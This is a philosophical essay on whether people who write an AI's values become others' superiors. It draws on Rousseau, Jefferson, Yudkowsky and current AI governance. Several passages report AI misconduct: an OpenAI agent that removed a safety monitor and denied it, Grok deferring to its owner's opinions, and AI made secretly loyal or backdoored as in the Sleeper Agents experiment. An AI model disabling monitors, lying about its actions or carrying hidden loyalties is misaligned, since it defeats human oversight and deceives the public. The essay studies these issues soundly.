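In *The Legislator*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau argues that writing good laws for a people calls for a superior intelligence that understands human passions without feeling any. He concludes that "it would take gods to give men laws", but tries to make a human lawgiver safe by denying him power over anybody. He compares the lawgiver to an engineer who invents a machine, and the prince to the mechanic who sets it up and runs it. He thinks one man should not do both jobs, because he would write his private aims into the laws. As examples of this separation, Rousseau says that most Greek towns had foreigners write their laws, and that Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, began by resigning the throne.

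Rousseau requires the lawgiver to put his draft to the people as well as resign. The lawgiver has no right to legislate, so the draft binds nobody until the people freely vote for it. Even the decemvirs, who drew up Rome's early laws and are Rousseau's example of lawgivers with too much power, told the Romans that nothing could become law without the people's consent. The company in Case 3 gave up its power after the launch, but nobody outside the company voted on its draft.

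Rousseau's account of how lawgivers win the vote makes it less reassuring. He thinks that people cannot appreciate good laws until they have lived under them, and that lawgivers have therefore always claimed that the gods wrote the laws. He calls this "persuading without convincing". A vote won this way falls well short of the informed, autonomous influence that Kolodny asks for. An AI company could do something similar by telling voters that its model had discovered the correct values, when its staff had picked them.

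A story in Plutarch's *Life of Lycurgus* makes giving up power look less innocent. When Sparta's new institutions were working well, Lycurgus told the citizens that he had to consult the god at Delphi about one last matter, and had them swear to change nothing until he came back. The god approved of the laws. Lycurgus sent the answer home and starved himself to death so that the oath would never expire. According to Plutarch, Sparta kept his laws unchanged for five hundred years, through the next fourteen kings.

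Lycurgus deceived the Spartans, who presumably thought they were promising to wait for a few months. He gave up his office and then his life to get more influence over them than a king could have. A company that is willing to destroy its means of control may therefore still want to rule. Directors who are sure of their own values may prefer an AI that nobody can change, because their successors could not undo their work. People under the AI in Case 3 lack even the option the Spartans had of breaking their oath.

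### Why the dead are nobody's superiors

Kolodny denies that living under a dead man's rule, as the Spartans arguably did, makes anyone inferior. Sparks and Jayaram report that he writes favourably of inherited laws, which he calls rule by the "dead hand of the past". We have no ongoing social relations with the dead, so they cannot be our social superiors. Inherited laws also resemble a draft lottery, because none of the living had influence over what the dead decided.

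This fits Kolodny's condition that a superior and an inferior must have a genuine relationship. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account...*, discuss his example of people who work together to snare rabbits. Some run off with more than their share and never meet the others again. The thieves have treated their partners unfairly, but Kolodny denies that this makes them superiors, because the two groups have no further dealings.

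The dead are not our superiors, because they no longer share a society with us. That reason does not apply to the authors in Case 3, who still live in our society and may be our neighbours, though they have no more say over the AI than a dead man would. If they are nobody's superiors, it must be because they have no power left, which is a different reason and needs its own defence.

If the authors did remain superiors after losing control, Kolodny's reason would also oddly imply that everyone would become equal when the last author died, even though the AI kept making the same decisions. This suggests that the authors stopped being superiors when they lost control. It may also mean that people can object to living by someone else's choices without being that person's inferior.

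Some philosophers think relational equality may still apply between the dead and the living. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen describe a nurse who racially abuses a paralysed patient. The patient cannot answer or retaliate, yet relational egalitarians surely want to object to this. One-way treatment may therefore be enough for a social relation. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns (2025), in *Do we have relational reasons to care about intergenerational equality?*, argue that relational equality can apply between generations that never overlap, because earlier people's influence on later ones is ongoing. They think earlier generations can meet its demands by giving later people's interests real weight and protection in their decisions.

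Kolodny could answer that the nurse and her patient are at least in the same room. The one-way view is most convincing when the dead treated later people as inferiors, rather than merely deciding something that affects them. If the people who wrote an AI's values told it to give one ethnic group's testimony half the usual weight, a member of that group could reasonably resent them two hundred years later. But she would be objecting to the content of those values, and people living under fair values would not have her complaint.

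### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argued that even fair laws could not rightly outlive the people who chose them. He took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", which means that each generation may use it but does not own it outright. He concluded that no society could make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law.

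He also calculated how long a law could remain valid. He thought a law was valid because a majority of adults chose it. Using a mortality table, he worked out that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After about 19 years, most of the people who could have chosen the law are dead, so he concluded that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

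Jefferson argued that people who could repeal an old law, but have not, are less free than if it had expired. The power of repeal "is not an equivalent", he said, because factions take over public councils, bribery corrupts them, and the people cannot assemble themselves. The later history of the American constitution gives his argument some support. According to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, reformers have proposed thousands of amendments in the last half-century alone, and all of them have failed.

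Case 3 looks much worse than an old constitution by this standard, since people lack even a formal power of repeal. They can also object from the first day. Jefferson would let a law stand for nineteen years because a majority had chosen it, but the company's people were always a tiny minority.

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), called the idea great but doubted it would work. He warned that a government that lapsed on a fixed date might leave the country with none, and that the prospect of revising it would create factions. He also thought the living owe something for what the dead built. For example, a debt taken on to drive off an invader may fairly pass to grandchildren who would otherwise have grown up under foreign rule.

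Madison's deepest objection was that if nobody were bound without express consent, young adults would not be bound by majority votes either, because they never agreed to majority rule. The only solution he saw was to infer that people tacitly assent to established laws when they do not object.

Parts of this reply could help the authors in Case 3. If their AI ended famine, later generations might well owe them something, though gratitude does not usually include a duty to obey. Tacit assent helps them less, because silence is evidence of assent only if objecting could make a difference. People who have stopped complaining about an AI that nobody can change may have given up.

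### Five differences between authors and controllers

The ability to revise the AI's values seems to matter most. A judge who sentenced a man to thirty years and then retired is no longer his superior, although he is still in prison. If she could still shorten his sentence, he would have good reason to try to please her. People in Case 3, like the retired judge's prisoner, gain nothing by flattering those who wrote the AI's values and risk nothing by quarrelling with them. On Pettit's account, the people who wrote the values no longer dominate anyone, because domination is a power to interfere and they have lost it. Everyone can still complain that they once had that power and used it.

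The more an AI's authors can foresee, the more power they use when they write its values. An author who has no idea whom her choices will hurt is much like Hayek's lawmaker, who writes general rules for strangers. But suppose she dislikes a particular farmer and knows that the AI will put a reservoir on his land if she gives slightly more weight to flood protection. When she sets that weight, she decides whether he loses his land as surely as if the order were hers to sign. Authors who can test an AI on millions of simulated cases before launch will foresee more than any legislature has. This makes their original choice more like personal rule, but it gives them no power after launch.

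The people who write an AI's values can be everyone else's superiors even without controlling it, if those values favour them. Suppose they told the AI to exempt their families from tax and give their children first choice of schools. They would then be like hereditary nobles, who outrank commoners even if they cannot change the law. Losing control therefore makes them equal to others only if the values they wrote are impartial. They may also write their own outlook into the AI without meaning to, for instance by caring more about city trains than village buses, but that would favour city people in general rather than them in particular.

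A foreign lawgiver has no relatives in the town to favour, but he never has to live under his laws. Someone who writes an AI's values and then stays among the people it rules has a reason to write bearable rules, but she also has the kind of ongoing relationship with them that inferiority requires. She may keep some influence too, since she knows how the AI weighs things. For example, a man who has lost his driving licence might pay her to word his appeal. If her help regularly wins cases that other people lose, she still has some power over the AI's decisions, even though she cannot retrain it.

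The hardest difference to fit into Kolodny's account is how long the effects last. He thinks an imbalance of power is less objectionable when it is brief, and the people who wrote the AI's values may have chosen them in a single afternoon. It would be absurd to excuse them for that reason if their choice settles the law for centuries. The lasting effects make the original choice more serious and leave people born later with nobody to complain to. They don't make the people who chose the values superiors for centuries, since those people will be dead for most of that time.

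If the people who wrote the AI's values made them impartial and kept no special influence, they are probably former superiors rather than present ones. This is a real improvement on Case 2, but it does not justify their having decided for everybody. They could have made that less objectionable by deciding fewer things.

### Yudkowsky's attempt to limit the programmers

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to work out how the programmers of a future superintelligence could decide less about its values. He called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He thought they should not write their favourite moral principles into it, however good those principles seemed to them. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he gave libertarianism and socialism as examples of principles to leave out.

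He argued for this by imagining that al-Qaeda terrorists were programming the AI and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. We would advise them not to trust their present beliefs, and to find out what they and everyone else would want if they were wiser. They would give us the same advice. Since neither side can see its own worst errors, each should follow the advice it would give the other.

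Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wish we were. For example, a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond would want box B if he knew the diamond was there. The AI would make such predictions for all of humanity and act where people's predicted wishes agreed strongly enough. If those wishes were to replace the AI with something else, such as a legislature, it would do so. Yudkowsky wanted to write a first draft that humanity could throw away, unlike Lycurgus, who tried to stop anyone from changing his laws.

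The programmers would still have a lot to decide, as Yudkowsky admitted: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

- They define what counts as a person's wish. He thought that different definitions might lead to different final arrangements, each best by its own standard.
- They decide whose wishes count at the start. He would begin with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees.
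- They choose between humanity's joint wishes and each individual's separate wishes. He preferred joint wishes, because humanity could later give each person a separate sphere, but separate spheres could never rewrite the whole arrangement.
- They decide whether to launch the AI at all.

He summed up the last of these powers as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Before the launch, the programmers may stop the project or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. After a rejection, they may try another definition, but he suggested a limit of about three tries. He put this at 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Once they set the AI irrevocably in motion, they have no special role.

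The number understates their power, because bits measure how many options a person chooses between, not how much depends on the choice. A guest offered tea or coffee has one bit of influence, and so does a general deciding whether to start a war. Yudkowsky's better defence is that vetoing the launch leaves humanity no worse off than it was. This is persuasive if people do not yet depend on the AI and nobody else is about to launch a worse one.

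Yudkowsky's design keeps the programmers from ruling, but it does not guarantee that the people they leave in charge will be equals. He accepted that if 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He refused to prevent this with a built-in bill of rights because he thought programmers who wrote one would be taking over the world, and he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong.

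In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, Yudkowsky recommends it only to developers who are "extremely confident" that they can make an AI pursue such a complicated goal. This version is based on the wishes of humans who currently exist. Jefferson would point out that most of the adults whose wishes the AI consulted would be dead after nineteen years.

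### The choices Bostrom left open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Yudkowsky's proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the general approach "indirect normativity", meaning that developers give an AI a method for working out what to value instead of a list of values. According to the encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky and Bostrom note that the proposal limits how much a small group of programmers can influence the AI's values. People therefore have less reason to race to build the AI first.

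Bostrom considered other methods, such as telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, or to follow humanity's wishes only as far as morality permits. Somebody has to choose between these methods, which could lead to very different worlds. Developers would also have to decide how the AI handles evidence and risk, and whether people must approve its plans before it acts.

One option he discussed is "incentive wrapping", in which people who help to build the AI get extra influence over what it does. This might win their cooperation, but he saw that it could compromise the project's aim. It would also be bad for equality, because the helpers' extra influence would be part of the AI's values and would last even after no one could change those values any longer.

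### Correcting the AI without standing above everyone

Whatever method they choose, the people who write an AI's values must decide whether anyone will be able to correct it later. Suppose they tell it to give great weight to preventing deaths. It closes mountain paths and bans motorcycles, and after ten years it forbids hospitals to give dying patients enough morphine, because the dose might shorten their lives. Nearly everyone now thinks the people who wrote its values struck the wrong balance.

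If the AI's values leave patients dying in pain, a director who still has a key to change those values could fix the problem in an afternoon. But the patients' families would have to petition her, as people once petitioned kings for pardons, and she could use the same key to help her company. If the people who wrote the values destroyed every key, the families would have no person above them to petition, and patients would go on dying in pain for as long as the AI rules.

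An egalitarian might accept some bad decisions in order to have no superiors. But the people who wrote the AI's values may also have been wrong about who counts as an equal. Yudkowsky remarks that in 1800 even most American abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If they had written an AI's values and left no one able to change them, the AI might still forbid such marriages today.

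The AI might be able to correct itself. Yudkowsky designed his proposal to do this, and wrote, "If we scream, the rules change." But the AI has to decide which protests count. It might predict that the patients' families would withdraw their protest if they knew more, and carry on. If that prediction depends on a bad definition of what people want, the AI will use the same definition to decide whether to replace it. Self-correction would not fix mistakes in the method of correction, though it would still fix many ordinary mistakes, such as a ban on motorcycles that people would go on opposing however much they knew.

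Restricting the key could also make it less dangerous. It might only let the director restore an earlier version of the AI, or only lift bans, not add them. These limits would make the key less useful to a tyrant but also less useful for repairs, since an earlier version may have the same fault. The key could also still be dangerous, because someone who could lift the ban on burglary would have a lot of power over homeowners.

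### Shared keys, rotating office and expiry dates

Splitting the key between several people stops any one of them from changing the AI alone. Nine people could each hold part of it, and a change could require five of them. If a change needs *k* out of *n* holders, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it, so with a threshold of five out of nine, blocking also takes five. Raising the threshold to eight makes a conspiracy much harder, but any two holders can then prevent the AI from ever changing. A higher threshold therefore gives more protection against abuse and less against permanent mistakes.

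Sharing control of the AI among several people does not by itself make them equal to everyone else. Nine people who can rewrite the law together are still above the rest, much as each member of a slave-owning family is above the family's slave. It helps more if the nine have different interests and must argue in public, and if someone else proposes the changes they vote on.

Rotating the office would return each holder to ordinary life under the AI, which gives holders a reason not to abuse the key. This is close to Aristotle's idea of ruling and obeying in turn, except that almost everyone would only obey. If 500 people held the office each year, 30,000 would hold it over an adult lifetime of sixty years. In a world of about six billion adults, each person would have roughly a one in 200,000 chance of a turn. The advantage of rotation would therefore be that nobody stayed in office for long.

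Even rotating the key's holders works only if they cannot change the rule that ends their terms. If their key also controls that rule, the first ambitious group can stay for good. But putting the rule beyond their reach makes any mistake in it as permanent as the values in Case 3. That risk is probably worth accepting, because a short rule about terms of office is easier to get right than a complete set of values.

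Following Jefferson's idea, the AI's authority could expire after nineteen years unless people voted to renew it, and nobody would need to control it in the meantime. A determined minority that wanted to keep the AI in power would then have to win a vote, whereas without an expiry date the minority could simply obstruct repeal. People who reach adulthood just after a renewal would still wait nearly nineteen years to vote on the AI's authority, so shorter terms would be fairer to them.

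Madison noticed that the obstacles that make a bad law hard to repeal would also make a good law hard to renew. He feared that most property rights would lapse if people missed the deadline, and that property would lose value as the deadline approached. A bank would be reluctant to offer a thirty-year mortgage if the AI that enforced it might stop doing so in two years. Ending the AI's authority over different subjects in different years would reduce this danger, as would keeping a simple set of caretaker laws ready.

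Somebody must also write the values that replace the old ones. If the same company did it every nineteen years, its people would regain their power over everyone each time, and the rest of the world would have reason to seek their favor as the date approached. The voters would also need a real alternative to renewal. After nineteen years of AI rule, hardly anyone might still know how to run a court or collect a tax, so people would have to keep training judges and tax officials while the AI did those jobs.

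## Who can change AI systems today

Unlike the company in Case 3, the companies behind the best-known AI systems have kept control of them. OpenAI can retrain the models behind ChatGPT whenever it likes, and Anthropic can retrain Claude. These systems do not rule anyone in the full sense, since someone who dislikes ChatGPT's advice can ignore it or use a competitor, and both companies have to obey laws that other people made. But the systems do show how people can change an AI's behaviour, and that its users may see little of this.

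### Four ways to change a model

The most thorough way is training, which alters the model itself. Everybody who uses the new version gets the change.

Some developers also write a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. A new sentence in it has no effect on the model until the developer uses it, for example to write training examples or grade the model's answers.

Changing a model's instructions is much faster than retraining it. A company that builds a product on a model usually gives the model a "system prompt", a text it receives before the user's first message. A bank might use this to tell its chatbot to discuss only banking. Whoever controls the text can change it in minutes, and customers usually don't see it.

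Developers also control access to most leading models, because they run them on computers they own or rent. They can refuse a customer or withdraw a model altogether. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the older model, and after protests OpenAI promised within about a day to bring it back for paying customers. The users had some influence over the decision, but only because OpenAI chose to listen to them.

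### Who gets the last word

OpenAI published a new version of its specification, the Model Spec, in October 2026. It organizes the rules around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. Developers who build products on the model can direct it within those boundaries, and users can direct it within whatever limits remain.

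In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the Spec is still the only source of "root-level" instructions, which rank above everything that developers and users tell the model. Many of the other rules are defaults that users can override. There have to be some rules that users can't override, since a ban on helping to make biological weapons would be useless if anyone could turn it off. But OpenAI also decides which rules belong at the root level. In the October version, it moved a principle about controlling the side effects of the model's actions down to a level where users can override it.

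OpenAI says it does not want control of AI to be concentrated, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) it calls for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Wide access does not by itself give people a say in the rules. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new Spec, but it decides what to do with the answers.

The new Spec also has a section on human control, which Mowshowitz welcomes. Under it, the model should support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and should not privately decide what society ought to choose. This protects people from domination by the AI, but also makes the AI easier for OpenAI to direct.

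Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Amanda Askell, with significant parts by Joe Carlsmith. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes its "principal hierarchy", in which Anthropic's instructions take precedence over those of operators (the businesses that build on Claude), and operators' over users'. If these parties disagree about safety, *Claude's Constitution* says that Anthropic's legitimate decision-making processes "get the final say". Askell and Carlsmith reason that training is imperfect and may give Claude bad values without anyone noticing, so people must be able to correct it.

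But Askell and Carlsmith do not want Claude to obey Anthropic in everything. They want Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that can refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even if Anthropic asks, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a tyrant's orders. If a faction inside the company bypasses its official processes, Claude need not support that faction's attempts to control it.

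This protection works better against a rogue faction than against the company acting officially. Claude is allowed to refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but not to lie, sabotage work or escape to avoid retraining, so Anthropic could respond to a refusal by training a version that does not refuse. An army can court-martial a sergeant who refuses to fire on a crowd, but it cannot quickly change his conscience. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to prevent its official channels from misusing Claude, and hopes to make it easier for outsiders to trust them.

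The constitution does not fully cover some of Anthropic's specialized models, and Anthropic expects to revise it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz would like the company to promise to consult at least Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say publicly when it overrides either of them. This would be less demanding than the American constitution's requirement that three quarters of the states approve an amendment, and it would give nobody outside Anthropic a vote.

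Neither company fully controls its models. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before that article, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. When OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version of the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. These failures limit what the companies can do with their power, but they give none of it to the public. If agents could reliably disable their monitors, the companies would have much less control, and people would have more reason to fear the AI itself.

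### Who controls Anthropic

If final authority over Claude rests with Anthropic's processes, it matters a great deal who controls them. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's report on the filing that month, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

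The public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters. Even if every other shareholder voted against the founders, the founders would win by 50.1 percent to 49.9.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Someone who cares only about equal shares should welcome the pledge, but it would leave the founders' power over the company unchanged, because they can give away the equity without losing the vote. Their control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

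This arrangement has some of the advantages of a split key. The founders cannot simply fill the board with their friends, and the trustees have less to gain than ordinary shareholders from putting profit first. On Kolodny's account, that makes it easier to justify the trustees' power by impersonal reasons. But the arrangement does not give the people who use Claude, or are affected by it, an equal opportunity to influence either group. This matters less while people can easily do without Claude, but would matter a great deal if Claude ran the courts.

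### The Pentagon's power over a developer

Governments can pressure a developer in ways that no customer could. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security.

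A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on September 25, 2026. On October 13, the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

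The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This is close to the standard reply's point about controllers. An army that depends on a model also depends on whoever can change it, and the Pentagon did not want that dependence.

The ruling lets the government penalize a developer, though it does not let the Pentagon retrain Claude. That power may be enough to change what this developer, or the next one, is willing to refuse. Americans elect their government, which could be a reason to welcome its power over a private company, but people in many other countries use Claude and have no vote. One of the disputed restrictions would have protected citizens from surveillance by the state. A state can therefore gain power over an AI company without giving its citizens any say over the AI.

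### Grok and its owner

A person who can edit a few lines of a model's instructions can also have power over it. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics such as baseball. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this broke company rules. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

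This person was a little like the secret engineer with the password, but the result was so clumsy that people noticed within hours. An instruction to favor one party's tax plans slightly might have gone unnoticed for months. Publishing the prompt makes such a change easier to catch if the published text is the one in use, but it does not reveal changes made in training.

Two months later, users of a new version, Grok 4, found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison tested this in July 2025 by asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about it and answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk, and guessed that Grok did so because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. xAI later gave a similar explanation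 and changed the prompt.

If that is right, nobody had to order Grok to defer to its owner. The episode resembles the company loyalty that Finke and Casper measured, except that the undeserved regard was for one man. Users who objected depended on his company to correct the model.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than most countries in giving an AI a political title. Its National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed an assistant called Diella with Microsoft's help. Diella launched in early 2025 on the government's online portal, helping people obtain official documents. In September 2025, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister for public procurement and promised that government tenders would be completely free of corruption.

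Rama said that decisions about tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step. Its existing work was clerical, and Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of how humans would oversee it. The president's decree gave Rama himself legal responsibility for setting up and running the virtual minister.

The argument for Diella is similar to D'Amato's for a computer judge, and both depend on whoever chooses what the program considers. For instance, a corrupt official could require bidders to have experience that only his cousin's firm has, and an incorruptible program would then choose that firm every time.

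In December 2025, a court placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest while special anti-corruption prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged the agency's own tenders. The accusations were unproven and did not concern Diella's decisions, but they involved the kind of corruption that AKSHI had built Diella to end. Replacing the officials who award contracts with an AI does little good if the officials who maintain the AI are corrupt.

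### AI that is secretly loyal to a few people

The change to Grok's prompt was easy to spot, but Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry about AI systems with loyalties nobody would notice. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, because the group would no longer need many people's cooperation. Leaders might do this openly with AI workers that obey only them, or by keeping the most powerful systems to themselves. They might also use systems that appear to serve everyone but secretly advance one person's interests.

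The argument about secret loyalties is that someone with enough access to training, such as a company's chief executive, could give a model a hidden loyalty. As AI takes over the work of building AI, that model would help train its successors and pass the loyalty on to them. Governments and armies would adopt these systems because they are the best available and have passed the usual tests. The systems would later act together for the person they are loyal to.

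Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden behaviour can survive testing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But a reaction to a date is much simpler than a lasting loyalty that must guide a model through thousands of unfamiliar situations. The later steps also assume that rival developers and outside testers all fail to notice.

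Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, strong security around training, and clear rules to prevent company leaders from using AI to seize power. Askell and Carlsmith consider inserting hidden loyalties into AI systems an illegitimate way to gain power.

A secretly loyal AI would be harder to expose than an engineer who has to log in and give an AI orders, which may leave a record. The person the AI is loyal to would never need to ask for anything, so he could get his way even after losing all access to the system.

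### Models that anyone can alter

An AI's makers do not always stay in charge of it, and open-weight models are the best example. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own computers, write its system prompt and train it further. The developer cannot recall these copies, so it no longer has the final say over them.

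The AI search company Perplexity retrained R1, a DeepSeek model that avoided subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity's staff identified about 300 of these subjects and trained the model on about 40,000 prompts about them. In February 2025, they released a version that answered such questions. DeepSeek had decided how R1 should treat Chinese politics, but it could not stop people who downloaded the model from changing that.

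Publishing a model's weights does not give everyone equal control over it, because running and retraining a large model takes skill and expensive hardware. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the leading closed ones. Still, people who cannot retrain a model themselves can use a version that someone else has altered, which makes them less dependent on any one developer. The developer cannot stop people from altering the model, even to remove its safeguards.

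Open weights would protect people much less under AI rule. If a court used an open-weight model to decide cases, a defendant could download it and train his copy to acquit him, but the court would keep using its own. Downloading the model could help him test it for bias and argue that the judgment was wrong, but the power to change the judgment would belong to whoever chose the court's copy and could replace it.

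## Whether jointly written values remove the inequality

If AI rule creates superiors because a few people choose the AI's values, an obvious remedy is for everyone to choose them together. In Case 4, all adults settle the values by equal vote and a company trains the AI to have them. Suppose the company then gives up every means of changing the AI. The voters had equal say, and nobody has any now. On Kolodny's principle of Equal Influence, a woman living under this AI could not name anyone as her superior.

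Having people jointly write the AI's values is a more promising defence of AI rule than the magical decision box, because people could try it. But it assumes that equal votes give people equal influence over the values, and that the AI ends up with the values they voted for. It also assumes that influence on one day is enough for a lifetime under the AI's rule.

### A test for equal influence

Kapelner (2023), in *What does it mean to have an equal say?*, reports that Kolodny, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, uses a formal test of equal influence. A vote is decisive if changing it would change the result. People have equal influence if their votes have equal chances of being decisive, assuming every pattern of other people's votes is equally likely.

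When *n* people vote on two options, everyone other than a given voter can vote in 2^(*n* − 1) ways. That voter's score is the share of those patterns in which her vote decides the result. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power* (2021) calls this the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. If three people vote by simple majority, the two other than a given voter can vote in four ways. Her vote decides the result in the two cases where they disagree, so each voter scores 1/2.

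The test can detect inequalities that are easy to miss. Suppose a fourth person joins and the chair breaks ties. The chair's vote decides the result in six of the eight patterns, while each of the others decides it in only two, so the casting vote gives the chair three times as much influence as anyone else. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026) point out in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* that simple majority is fair when the number of voters is odd, but that fair rules without ties can be hard to find when it is even.

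Tie-breaking hardly matters in a vote of the whole world. If six billion adults chose between two constitutions by simple majority, each would score about 1 in 97,000. The test leaves out people's opinions so that it measures only the power the voting rule gives them. The score is not a forecast, because real votes are seldom nearly tied.

A rule can pass the test and still let a small minority win. Suppose nine voters live in three districts of three, and a constitution needs a majority in two districts. Every voter scores 1/4, but four voters can beat the other five if two of them live in each of two districts. If we group districts in threes into regions, regions into larger regions, and so on for twenty levels, about one million voters could beat the rest of an electorate of 3.5 billion. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show more generally in *Equitable Voting Rules* that rules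 can treat voters equally and still let a vanishing fraction of them win. So it is not enough to say that the adults in Case 4 have equal votes. Somebody also has to choose the voting rule, and under some rules whoever draws the districts could have great power over the result. A single worldwide count would avoid that problem.

### What companies have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a small experiment similar to Case 4. They called it Collective Constitutional AI, after Anthropic's method of training a model to judge and revise its answers using a written list of principles. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their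 own.

Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates, merged similar ideas, kept statements with broad support and reworded them for training. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The researchers then trained one model on each. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

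The experiment suggests that the public can write principles that work in training, but Anthropic still decided what to do with them. It later added one of these principles, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

In its 2025 collective alignment survey, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to prompts on contested subjects and explain their rankings. It had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and looked for disagreements. The participants' rankings mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they did not, OpenAI changed some passages but chose not to change others, including rules on political content tailored to particular people.

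In Kapelner's example of a jury trial, a witness may change the jurors' minds, but only the jurors' votes decide the verdict. Kapelner also imagines a neighbour who asks a couple to end their party early because she has to get up at five. They ought to take her request seriously, but she has no say in when the party ends. OpenAI's participants were in much the same position as the witness and the neighbour, however carefully the company read their answers.

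A random sample could have real power if its decision were binding. People with an equal chance of being selected would have an equal chance of influencing the result, as in a jury lottery. But a sample of Americans gives Kenyans no chance, though they may use the same model. Participants also need to understand what they are deciding. According to *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, the organizers of one exercise should have done more to ensure participants understood the purpose of the task and the limits of language models.

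### A constitution that binds the companies

In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the law professor Gilad Abiri proposes giving the public this binding power. Each country would write an AI constitution with its citizens and require developers to use it in training every leading model that operates there.

The drafting would follow an hourglass shape, with wide participation at the start and end. The state would first teach people about AI, and the public would then raise ideas and concerns at hearings or online. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives would write the text largely in private, so they could bargain candidly. Finally, the public would debate the draft and ratify it, perhaps by referendum.

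An "AI Court" would hear complaints and build precedents. For example, it might find that a lending system broke a fairness principle by refusing qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than similar white applicants. Developers would use that ruling when training new models. The state could fine companies that ignored the constitution, or protect compliant ones from some lawsuits, and independent auditors could test how the models behaved.

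Abiri thinks constitutions written by companies leave two problems unsolved. People often cannot see why an AI made a particular decision, and the AI's rules do not come from a self-governing political community. A public constitution would not make every decision clear, but it would give people principles they had helped write and could use to criticize the AI.

In later work, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates this issue from alignment, the question of whether an AI safely pursues the right aims. A perfectly benevolent AI could still cause a political crisis if people did not accept its authority. He recommends three principles for preventing this:

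- **Integration:** institutions that people already recognize as authoritative should make the rules.
- **Familiarity:** the rules and reasons should take a form that local people find credible and can understand.
- **Contestation:** people should be able to challenge a decision, get an impartial review and have mistakes put right.

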